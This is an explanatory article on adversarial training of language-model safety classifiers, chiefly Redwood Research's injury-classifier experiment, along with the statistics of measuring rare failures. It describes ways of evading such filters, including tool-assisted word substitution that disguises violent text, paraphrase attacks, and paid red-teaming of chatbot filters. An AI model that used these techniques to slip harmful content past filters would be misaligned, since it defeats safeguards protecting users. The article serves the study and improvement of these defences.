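# Why adversarial training often fails to reduce failure rates in language model classifiers

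## What does adversarial training do to a text classifier, and how is success measured?

Adversarial training aims to make a machine learning model more reliable. People or programs search for inputs the model gets wrong, label them correctly and train the model on them, usually over several rounds. The method began in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. Researchers later applied it to text classifiers, which sort passages into categories such as spam and not spam, or harmful and harmless. Companies use these classifiers as filters around chatbots, where average accuracy matters less than the rare harmful text the classifier misses.

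An adversarial example is an input written or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong while a human labeller would still get it right. Training on many such examples often fails to lower a classifier's failure rate everywhere, although one would expect it to. In the best documented case, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained a classifier to spot injuries in stories. Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack but did not measurably change its failure rate on ordinary stories. Both findings can be true because they come from different measurements.

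### From language model to classifier

A language model predicts words using a final layer, the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers by replacing that layer with a classification head, a smaller layer that scores only the categories. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 20,000 labelled examples for each task.

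With two categories, the arithmetic of the head is short. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, write it as

$$f(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that the network condenses the text into, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is a score, which people often read as the probability that the text is harmful. The filter rejects any text that scores above a threshold and passes the rest.

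Such a filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful text that scores below the threshold and gets through, and a false positive is a harmless text that the filter rejects. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that get through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, sometimes by a lot. Kezins and colleagues built a classifier for toxic text on BERT, a small and fairly old language model. At a threshold of 0.48, it caught 86% of the toxic texts, and 93% of the texts it flagged were toxic. For 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts, that would mean 14 misses and 6 false alarms. At a threshold of 0.13, it caught every toxic text, but only 63% of the texts it flagged were toxic, so there would be about 59 false alarms. The researchers chose the lower threshold to catch every toxic text in their evaluation set, so the classifier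 could still miss toxic texts outside that set.

The classifier's weights were identical at both settings, so a drop in misses is evidence of better training only if the false alarm rate stayed the same. One remedy is to set the false alarm rate first and then compare misses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* when they compared two of Anthropic's chatbot filters. They set the thresholds so that each filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection, then counted what got through.

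The usual threshold of 0.5 is only a convention. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for South-East Asian languages, tested two fine-tuned safety classifiers across the whole range of thresholds. Their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was highest at a threshold near 0.1. A conservative threshold is much lower and accepts many false alarms to keep misses rare; for the injury classifier it was around 0.002. The usual training loss is poorly suited to thresholds that low. Ziegler and colleagues point out in their appendix that it gives a model the same credit for raising a violent text's score from 1% to 2% as for raising it from 50% to 100%. With the threshold at 2%, only the increase from 1% to 2% can affect a decision.

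### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training looks for the parameters, the network's adjustable weights, that give the lowest average loss over the training data. The loss is a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside that average. Over $n$ training examples, their objective comes to this:

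$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \ell_\theta(x', y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $x_i$ is an input from the ordinary data, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell_\theta$ is the loss. The set $A(x_i)$ contains every altered version of $x_i$ that the attacker may produce, and $x'$ is one of them. The inner search is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most while the parameters stay fixed. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those altered inputs, without changing the inputs themselves.

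If the worst loss becomes small for every input, no allowed change can fool the model. This guarantee covers only the allowed changes, and in practice it also depends on an inner search that comes close to the worst case. For images, there is some evidence that the search does. Mądry and colleagues attacked with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and for any one image the searches ended at very similar losses. A much worse change may still exist, but a search of this type is unlikely to find it. Training against the attack made the models considerably more robust, but they still made errors. Their best model for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, and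 their model for small colour photographs kept 46%.

Nobody can run the same check on a person who rewrites sentences. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) train a filter to find hostile instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads, and they call an exhaustive search over rewordings intractable. Their objective gives a weight $\alpha$ to the loss on attacked documents and $1-\alpha$ to the loss on the originals, so it also differs from the pure worst case. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training, and a larger $\alpha$ generally makes the filter more resistant to attack but somewhat less useful.

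In practice, adversarial training of a text classifier is a loop:

1. People or programs attack the current classifier and keep the inputs that it appears to get wrong.
2. Human labellers decide what the correct label of each input is.
3. The developers add the labelled inputs to the training pool, next to the ordinary examples.
4. They retrain the classifier on the enlarged pool and attack the new version.

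The pool therefore contains only the inputs the attackers thought of, while the formula requires the worst input that exists. Some developers depart further from the formula. In one of their two methods, Liu and colleagues have a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences without testing the paraphrases against the filter. They describe this method as far weaker than the adaptive attacks used in security evaluations, but it takes far fewer resources.

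### Why text is harder than images

Image attacks are usually not allowed to change any pixel by more than a small fixed amount. A photograph of a bird still shows a bird after any such change, so the original label stays correct and a computer can generate millions of correctly labelled adversarial examples. Text has no equivalent limit, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and two sentences that differ by only a few edits may mean opposite things. Kezins and colleagues describe defining a workable and meaningful neighbourhood around a piece of text as an open problem.

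Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to alter the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent words inside the network. Embeddings can be changed continuously, as images can, but the altered vectors may not correspond to any text that someone could type. Howe and colleagues instead append a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the input and leave the rest unchanged. Two of their tasks are designed so that this doesn't change the true label, and for the others they checked a random sample by hand. A third approach replaces individual words with similar ones and assumes that the meaning stays the same.

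That last assumption often fails. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, contains a case in which the attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" and made a negative text positive, so a classifier that answers "positive" is right. When human workers checked samples from the collection, between 61.1% and 73.9% of the attacked texts had kept their label, depending on the attack. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 people texts from nine word-swapping attacks. The participants correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. Since people also mislabel some unaltered reviews, the attacks probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error. For two of the nine attacks, agreement with the original label was little better than chance. Human-written alterations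 can also change the label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the human-written alterations that fooled the classifier preserved the original sentiment.

Wrong labels in the training data train the classifier to make mistakes, and wrong labels in the test set cause its correct decisions to be counted as failures.

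An unrestricted attack removes the limit on changes to the input. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture to a program that tells birds from bicycles. Because an attack didn't have to start from a picture with a known label, people had to judge every submission, and an attack was accepted only if all the judges agreed that the picture was unambiguous. *SCOOTER* (2025), a later framework for evaluating such images, makes human annotators' labels part of the formal definition.

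A free rewrite of a text is an unrestricted attack and needs the same human judgement, which makes each example expensive. The correct label is also sometimes unclear, because an attacker looking for sentences that confuse a classifier will find many that confuse people. The labellers of the injury classifier's test data disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary texts and 10.2% of adversarial ones.

### Four measures of success

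The random failure rate is how often the classifier fails on inputs drawn at random from ordinary use, with no attacker involved. It can be calculated over the harmful texts alone or over all texts. If 100,000 random texts include 2,000 harmful ones and the classifier misses 4 of them, its false negative rate on random data is 0.2%. It has failed on 0.004% of all texts, which is how often a user will run into a failure.

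Developers can also measure success on a stored set of attacks, by keeping the adversarial examples from an earlier round and counting how many each new classifier gets wrong. A related measure is the attack success rate, which Howe and colleagues define as the share of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack and gets wrong after it. This excludes inputs that the classifier already got wrong without an attack. Stored sets are easy to reuse and test every model on the same examples. But if attackers kept only the texts that fooled a certain model, that model fails on 100% of the set by construction, and almost any later model will look like an improvement. For the same reason, Brown and colleagues expected fixed attacks to lead to defences that work well only against those attacks.

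A tester can also measure the effort needed to find a new failure, in minutes of a person's time, queries or edits. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports both the attack success rate and the average number of editing steps, with a limit of 512 steps. It found that a lower limit could make a model look more robust than it was. The effort also depends on the attacker's skill and tools, so a longer search reflects the particular attacker as well as the model.

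None of these counts distinguishes a borderline sentence from an explicit description of a killing, so severity needs its own measure. A failure is severe when the classifier misses an input that any reader would recognize as harmful. Ziegler and colleagues called such failures "egregious" and had a researcher rate a small sample of failures from 1 to 10.

In real systems, one of these measures can improve while another does not. Cunningham and colleagues compared filter designs rather than amounts of adversarial training, but they reported several measures for each design. They paid people to attack the filters and counted a high-risk failure whenever one attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Their older filter had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts and its successor had 2 in 226,000, so the rate fell by about half. But the share of failures in which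 the attack worked on all eight questions did not fall, with four of the 13 for the older filter and one of the two for its successor. A third, cheaper design had 5 failures in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as the second, but attackers needed less time on average to find a failure, 33 hours. All these differences are uncertain because the second and third designs had so few failures, and the company changed the questions and the payment scheme before it tested the third.

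Adversarial training can greatly reduce failures on stored attacks without changing the random failure rate. Suppose a filter for violent threats misses 20 of every 10,000 threats in ordinary messages, and all 20 imply the threat without using a violent word. Attackers discover that the filter does not react to the names of antique weapons, so they write 1,000 threats that mention halberds and falchions, all of which get through. The developers train on 500 of these and keep the other 500 as a test. The new filter misses 25 of the 500 test threats, so the failure rate on that set has dropped from 100% to 5%. But threats in ordinary messages don't mention antique weapons, and the filter still misses 20 in 10,000. Attackers now need much longer to get a threat through if they rely on antique weapons, but they can succeed as quickly as before with an implied threat.

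The arithmetic behind this is a weighted sum. If $p_k$ is the share of ordinary harmful texts that belong to type $k$, and $m_k$ is the filter's miss rate on that type, then the false negative rate on random data is

$$R = \sum_k p_k\, m_k$$

Training on attacks lowers $m_k$ for the types that the attackers used. If those types rarely occur in ordinary use, $p_k$ is close to zero and $R$ barely changes, even if $m_k$ falls a lot. If antique weapons had appeared in one in a thousand ordinary threats, the original filter would have missed 30 threats in 10,000 and the retrained one between 20 and 21, so the same training would have reduced misses by about a third.

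## What did the injury-classifier experiment do and find?

Redwood Research used stories as harmless practice for AI systems in which a single mistake could be catastrophic. People can check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions produced once the system is in use. In the experiment, an injury to a character stood in for the catastrophe. According to Redwood Research's September 2022 retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team originally aimed to build a system that never, as far as it could tell, described an injury.

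### The task and the filter

The system read three sentences from a piece of fan fiction, an amateur story about existing characters, and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. A generator proposed the sentence, and a classifier scored it for injury. If the score was above the threshold, the generator tried again, up to 100 times. The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on an archive of fan fiction. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa V3, a language model with only 304 million parameters.

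Labellers judged whether the new sentence contained an injury. They answered yes if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the first three sentences was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut counted, as did illness and death. The definition therefore covered many indirect references, such as a passing mention of someone who has died. Labellers could also answer "unsure", which the team treated as an injury during training to make the classifier cautious.

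*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* gives two reasons for choosing this task: people without special training can recognise an injury, and a fairly small model can do the task acceptably well. The drawback is that people had to label all the data. More than 100 people contributed labels, but 25 of them supplied over 95%.

An early mistake narrowed the range of stories. The team fine-tuned the generator on only a small part of the archive, taken in alphabetical order of file name, and stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider came near the top. This generator wrote the last sentence of every "ordinary" story in the experiment. In an August 2022 interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan asked Ziegler, the paper's lead author, whether the mistake had affected the results. Ziegler conceded that the test on ordinary text might cover only a particular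 kind of injury.

To set the threshold, the team asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences from the generator, and worked out how much quality the stories would lose at each threshold. It then chose the lowest one with almost no loss, about 0.002 for every classifier in the experiment. At that threshold, a classifier rejected about a quarter of random snippets (a snippet is the three sentences plus the new one) and more than half of the sentences the generator proposed in use. Contractors still preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A story can continue in many ways, so rejecting a harmless sentence does little to lower its quality. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect such a strict filter to lower quality more on a task with fewer good answers.

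### Three rounds of attacks

The baseline classifier was trained on 166,210 snippets, none of which came from attacks. Only about 2.4% of random snippets contain an injury, so the team searched the stories for passages likely to include one. For example, the word "sliced" suggested an injury if "sword" appeared nearby and "bread" did not. This search raised the share of training snippets with injuries to 10%.

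In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote texts by hand. They typed a prompt and a completion into a web page that showed the classifier's score, and could submit the text once the score fell below 0.05 if they believed it still described an injury. This gave 1,492 snippets for training. In the second round, GPT-3, a much larger language model, rewrote such attacks with new names and details but the same events. The team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and labellers checked them. Checking a text is much faster than inventing one, so this round yielded 12,514 snippets.

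For the third round, the team built a tool to help contractors disguise existing violent passages. The tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor had to find replacements that lowered the score but kept the injury. This round added 4,904 tool-assisted rewrites.

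In one recorded attack, the original passage had a character who expects to search through over a hundred bodies in one building, and the classifier scored it 0.67. The attacker replaced words a few at a time, changing binoculars to a rifle, for example. A clause that the attacker added by hand raised the score from 0.066 to 0.11, but after 23 minutes the score was down to 0.002. By then the text was barely coherent. One of the last versions has someone "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" in a maze.

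The team also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that do well on some measure, but they had trouble finding a suitable measure. Ziegler argued to Filan that a program able to tell real injuries from harmless text would itself be the better classifier. The team settled for rewarding texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Often one classifier had raised a false alarm rather than the other missing an injury, and the model kept producing similar texts, so the team went back to having people write the attacks.

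Labellers made the final decision on whether the attackers' texts were injurious. They judged 46% of the manual attacks, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites to be injurious, about a third of the 18,910 snippets overall. The rest included texts that the classifier had been right to accept. All the snippets went into training with the labels they were given.

The team then trained four classifiers for comparison:

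| Classifier | Ordinary snippets | Snippets from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 166,210 | 0 |
| With manual attacks | 164,718 | 1,492 |
| With paraphrases as well | 152,204 | 14,006 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well (final) | 147,300 | 18,910 |

The total is the same in every row because the team removed one ordinary snippet at random for each attack it added. Training set size therefore can't explain any advantage a later classifier has. For each row, the team trained 25 models with different settings and random starting points and kept the one with the lowest false negative rate.

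The design has two limits. Each classifier kept the attacks from the earlier rounds, so the comparison can't show what tool-assisted rewrites would have achieved alone. All four classifiers, including the baseline, also went through a milder automatic form of adversarial training that slightly perturbs the model's inputs, so the experiment measures only what written attacks add to this training.

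### Attacks took twice as long

To measure the effect, contractors used the tool to attack the finished classifiers over 14 days. Each contractor worked on a randomly assigned classifier for the day, without being told which one it was. They again rewrote injurious passages, but now the score had to fall below the classifier's real threshold, which was roughly 25 times stricter than the limit used during training. Other contractors checked that each rewrite still described an injury. The team divided the total time by the number of successful rewrites. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and the final classifier without the tool.

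*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports these average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The speed-up in the last column is one average divided by the other.

| Classifier attacked | Minutes per success with the tool | Minutes per success without it | Speed-up from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 (12 to 14) | 20 (16 to 24) | 1.5 times |
| Final | 26 (24 to 29) | 44 (31 to 67) | 1.7 times |

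Adversarial training therefore doubled the time with the tool and multiplied it by 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5) without the tool. The intervals for the two classifiers don't overlap in either column, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The time also rose with each successive classifier, although only the final one had trained on tool-assisted rewrites. The researchers conclude that the different attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses, so training on one gives some protection against another.

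The doubling is small compared with the original aim, since thirteen extra minutes would not stop a determined attacker. One reader of Redwood's first announcement had hoped for a classifier that an unaided person could not fool at all, and suspected that the first doubling is much easier to achieve than later ones.

The times also depend on what counted as a success, and many of the successes were doubtful. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers, they had to answer yes or no for the test labels, with no "unsure" option. In one successful rewrite, John agrees to send Sara a text message about the weather if he manages to wound a certain man. In the last sentence, Sara receives a message about snow. This is an injury under Redwood's definition, but the reader has to infer it, and missing it isn't the kind of failure the project set out to prevent. The remaining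 failures may have become milder too, since the researcher rated them as somewhat less severe for the later classifiers, without knowing which classifier each text had fooled. This is weak evidence, though, because there was only one rater and ten texts per classifier.

The team also tested each classifier on the rewrites that contractors had written to fool the other three. Later classifiers missed fewer of the rewrites aimed at earlier ones, and the final classifier caught most of them. But rewrites aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The researchers infer that the final classifier's weaknesses were largely old ones that training had failed to remove. If training had created new ones, contractors should have found texts that fooled the final classifier but not the baseline.

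This inference is reasonable for the gaps the contractors found. But Ziegler told Filan that they used only a handful of strategies, so training could have opened a gap in some kind of text that nobody tried. A text ambiguous enough to pass the hardest classifier may also pass any of the others for the same reason, in which case its success against the baseline is weak evidence of where the weakness came from.

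### No measurable change on ordinary stories

For the test without an attacker, the team collected 100,033 new random snippets. Two people labelled each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of the 2,447 injurious snippets, the classifier trained with manual attacks missed three, and the baseline and the other two classifiers missed two each. The false alarm rate also changed little. The baseline rejected 25.5% of the harmless snippets, the final classifier rejected 24.5%, and the other two rejected slightly more.

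The four classifiers missed four different snippets between them. All four missed a remark about someone's "past life", which implies a death only on a technical reading. The three earlier classifiers also missed a sigh of "Not like Alex", which in context means that Alex has died. The final classifier caught that one but missed a remark that a man "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which the other three had caught. The man might have been ill, hurt or just drunk. These counts are too small to tell a modest improvement from none.

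A user of the system would care about the share of finished stories in which an injury gets through. Ziegler told Filan that the false negative rate doesn't give this directly, because after a violent opening the generator may propose 20 sentences before the classifier accepts one, and each injurious proposal is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. The team therefore gave more weight to openings with many rejections. It estimated a failure rate of 0.003% for the baseline and 0.002% for the final classifier, and both margins of error included zero.

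Without any filter, about 2.4% of the completions described an injury. The baseline had therefore removed nearly all injuries from ordinary stories before anyone wrote an attack. The researchers attribute much of this reliability to the strict threshold, which they could use because rejecting harmless sentences barely hurt the stories.

### How Redwood's claims changed

Redwood announced the results in May 2022 with a blog post and the first version of the paper. In the post, Redwood presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make advanced AI systems less likely to deceive the people who train them. It described the trained classifiers as significantly harder to break, and it considered their unchanged performance on ordinary stories good news because the new training data had not made them worse at that task.

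The post also reported that contractors with the attack tool could find an adversarial example against the baseline every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Finding a failure by random sampling would have meant labeling about 30,000 snippets for around $10,000, so the tool looked about a thousand times cheaper. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also find failures much faster than random sampling would. The thousandfold saving came mostly from having a person deliberately search for failures. In the same online discussion, the team estimated that the tool itself contributed something like a factor of 10, but said it had not measured this as rigorously.

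The tool's speed-up, measured later in the smaller experiment without it, was 1.5 times against the baseline and 1.7 times against the final classifier. Redwood Research rounds this to "twice as fast" in the retrospective. It also guesses that the tool helps much more with severe failures, because a clear description of an injury needs many replacements before the classifier accepts it. This is plausible, but the timing experiment can't confirm it because most of its examples were weak.

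In August, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hopes. He said adversarial training had neither improved nor measurably harmed reliability on ordinary stories. It had helped somewhat against the kinds of attack the team trained on, but he thought it had probably achieved little against some others. He also regretted defining injury so broadly. He would have preferred to train the classifier on a wide set of injuries and test it only on a narrower set of unmistakable ones, to leave a safety margin between the two.

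The revised paper, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later in 2022, added the times without the tool and included the doubling in its abstract. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* describes the work as exploratory and acknowledges that the training did not eliminate failures. It still uses the favourable wording that adversarial training "did not hurt performance" on ordinary stories.

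Redwood Research's September retrospective is much blunter. Redwood writes that the project "fell well short" of its target, since failures still turned up in random samples. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated severe failures: a researcher using the tool had found a plainly described death that the classifier let through. Redwood called the tone of its first post "too positive", said it regretted giving a misleading impression, and added a note to the post.

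The retrospective and the published paper base their conclusions on the same test of ordinary stories. Each classifier had two or three misses, which can fairly be described as either "did not hurt" or "did not reduce", although so few misses can't rule out a small change. The two accounts use different standards of success. Unchanged performance on ordinary text is a good outcome for a method meant to protect against unusual attacks, but Redwood had wanted a system that never failed, so by that standard the lack of improvement was a failure.

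Redwood Research also came to suspect that much of the gain against attacks was due to the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attack data, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. If so, the doubled attack times are real but are only weak evidence of how the classifier would handle other harmful texts.

Even so, Redwood Research declined to call the outcome a demonstrated negative result. Poor training choices could explain it, and follow-up checks had shown that the classifier failed to learn even the tool-assisted rewrites it trained on. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of these flaws from the limits of the method. Redwood therefore treats the project as evidence that a team making many mistakes in a difficult setting shouldn't expect robustness to come easily, but as little evidence about what a better-run project could achieve on a more tractable task.

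## Could random testing have shown a lower failure rate?

Redwood's test on ordinary stories was too small to show whether adversarial training had lowered the failure rate, because the baseline classifier already failed so rarely. This is a floor effect, in which a measurement already close to its lowest possible value can't fall much further.

### How little the baseline left to improve

Filtering with the baseline classifier had already cut the share of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. Even if adversarial training had removed all the remaining injuries, the rate would have fallen by only about three in 100,000 outputs. The first version of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* describes 0.003% as near the limit of what the team could measure.

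The baseline could reject a quarter of harmless snippets without harming the stories much because nearly every opening has some continuation that it accepts. The baseline rejected all 100 attempted continuations for only four of 5,000 openings, and the final classifier did so for 13.

The near-even split between filtered and unfiltered sentences (49.3% for the baseline's filtered sentences) partly reflects automatic ties. If the unfiltered sentence also passed the filter, the team recorded a tie without asking anyone to compare the two. This is fair, since both sentences then come from the same pool, but it accounts for roughly 73% of the comparisons. In the remaining 27%, the filtered sentence must have won about 47% of the time, so the loss was small even there.

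On a task where rejections do more harm, developers would have to use a looser threshold and accept more misses, so any effect of adversarial training would be easier to detect.

### Two rates and a threshold

The main results table in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* lists the four classifiers' thresholds as percentages: 0.174%, 0.208%, 0.174% and 0.18%. These are easy to mistake for failure rates.

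The baseline's two misses among 2,447 injurious snippets give a false negative rate of 0.08%. This is nearly 30 times the 0.003% failure rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that describe an injury. If $m$ is the false negative rate, $q$ the share of random snippets with an injury and $a$ the share of snippets that the filter accepts, then the failure rate among accepted outputs is roughly

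$$F \approx \frac{m\,q}{a} = \frac{0.00082 \times 0.0245}{0.727} \approx 0.000028$$

or 0.0028%. It is much lower than the false negative rate mainly because injuries are rare to begin with.

The team's own estimate is slightly different because it corrects for repeated attempts. For each opening, the generator wrote 100 alternative sentences, and the team calculated the share that the classifier accepted. An opening where the classifier accepted one sentence in 20 counted 20 times as much as one where it accepted them all. The weights ranged from 1 to 100, so a single miss after a violent opening could account for most of the estimate. One extra miss with a weight of 50 would have raised the baseline's estimate from 0.003% to about 0.05%.

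The 95% confidence intervals were 0 to 0.007% for the baseline and 0 to 0.0056% for the final classifier. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data and recording how much the estimate varies. Both intervals start at zero because, with two misses in the data, about one resample in seven contains neither. But the true rate can't be zero if the labels on the two missed snippets are right. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* warns that the upper limits are probably too low, because the sample may have missed a few failures with large weights.

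### What two or three misses can show

The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact confidence interval for the false negative rate, containing every true rate reasonably compatible with the two observed misses. At the interval's lower end, two or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at its upper end, the same is true of two or fewer.

| Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
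|---|---|---|
| 2 (baseline, paraphrases, final) | 0.08% | 0.01% to 0.30% |
| 3 (manual attacks) | 0.12% | 0.03% to 0.36% |

The upper end of the first interval is about 30 times the lower end. If the baseline and final classifier results are treated as separate samples with two misses each, the data are compatible with the final classifier missing injuries anywhere from one-fourteenth as often to 14 times as often as the baseline. Random testing could therefore have failed to detect a 90% reduction in the miss rate.

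Even a perfect score would not have shown a lower failure rate. When a test finds no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is close to $3/n$ (the rule of three). With no misses among 2,447 injurious snippets, the team could have said with 95% confidence that the false negative rate was below 0.12%. But the baseline's observed rate was 0.08%, and a classifier with that true rate would get a perfect score by luck about one time in seven.

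All four classifiers judged the same snippets, which allows a sharper comparison using McNemar's test. The test uses only the snippets on which two classifiers disagree. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and the test measures how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be by chance. The baseline and the final classifier disagreed on two injurious snippets, and each caught one that the other missed. At best, the final classifier could have caught both of the baseline's misses and added none of its own. That would have given a p-value of 0.5, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching the threshold would have required at least six disagreements, all in the final classifier's favor. Because the baseline had made only two mistakes, no result on this test set could have been a statistically significant improvement.

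### How large a test would have been needed

Suppose that adversarial training really did halve the false negative rate, from 0.082% to 0.041%. A common standard is to make the test large enough for an 80% chance of detecting such a change, which is called 80% power. For two separate samples, the number of injurious snippets per classifier is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

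where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 58,000 injurious snippets, on which one classifier would miss about 47 and the other about 24. Since only 2.4% of random snippets contain an injury, the team would have had to label about 2.4 million of them, 24 times as many as it did. Redwood had estimated around $10,000 for labelling 30,000 snippets, so the cost would have been about $800,000.

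Testing both classifiers on the same snippets saves money because one set of labels serves both, and because fewer snippets are needed if the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

| Test design | Injurious snippets | Random snippets to label |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 58,000 for each classifier | 2.4 million for each classifier |
| Same snippets, no shared misses | 58,000 | 2.4 million |
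| Same snippets, baseline shares half of the final classifier's misses | 38,000 | 1.6 million |
| Same snippets, baseline shares all of them | 19,000 | 0.8 million |

In the actual test, the baseline also missed one of the two snippets that the final classifier missed, which is closest to the third row. These figures assume the baseline's true failure rate is exactly 0.08%. If it were at the upper end of the interval, separate samples of about 16,000 injurious snippets each would be enough, but at the lower end each sample would need about 480,000.

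The quality of the labels would also limit what larger samples could show. The labellers disagreed on 391 of the random snippets, almost 200 times as many as the baseline missed. Of the four snippets that any classifier missed, the researchers considered only one, the remark that implies Alex's death, clearly injurious. Halving the false negative rate would mean one fewer miss per 2,400 injurious snippets, and even a small rate of labelling mistakes could hide a change of that size.

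An easier option was to loosen the threshold. If the baseline had missed about 47 of the 2,447 injurious snippets, or 2%, the existing test set would have been large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* plotted the error rates of all four classifiers at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1 and found no meaningful difference between them, even at the looser settings where misses were more common. This is better evidence against a large improvement than the two or three misses at the chosen thresholds. However, the failures that matter most score below 0.002, and training could affect them differently from snippets that score 0.05, which the classifier rates as slightly suspicious.

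Redwood writes that adversarial training did not reduce the random failure rate, but the data show only that the team measured no reduction, not that there was none. To show that, the team would have had to decide in advance how small a change is too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

The data do limit how much adversarial training could have helped in absolute terms. If the baseline's failure rate was at most about 0.007%, no training could have prevented more than about seven injurious outputs per 100,000. A reduction that small hardly matters for a story generator. But for a system that produces 100 million outputs, a drop from 0.003% to 0.0015% would mean 1,500 failures instead of 3,000, and this experiment could not have detected it.

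### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

The first version of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* supposed that random sampling was probably the only unbiased way to estimate such a low failure rate, and suggested that future work accept some bias in return for precision. Importance sampling is an exception where the necessary probabilities can be calculated. The tester samples from a different distribution in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so:

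$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ in ordinary use, $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered distribution, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failures occur once in 10,000 ordinary samples but once in ten altered ones, 500 altered samples contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of about 1/1000. 500 ordinary samples would usually contain none.

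In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tested methods for estimating how often random strings of tokens would make a model choose a particular next token. They used three very small language models. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, and they picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to reliably produce any of these tokens.

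Two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates. The main alternative was activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the rare output would occur. It was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding a failure. Importance sampling does, and its estimate leaves out any type of failure the search misses. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, so the training and the estimate can miss the same failures. The experiment was far from realistic, because the inputs were mostly incoherent and each output was a single token.

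Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from chatbots with up to about 14 billion parameters. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding to its internal activations a vector that makes harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the copy and reweighted the answers. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

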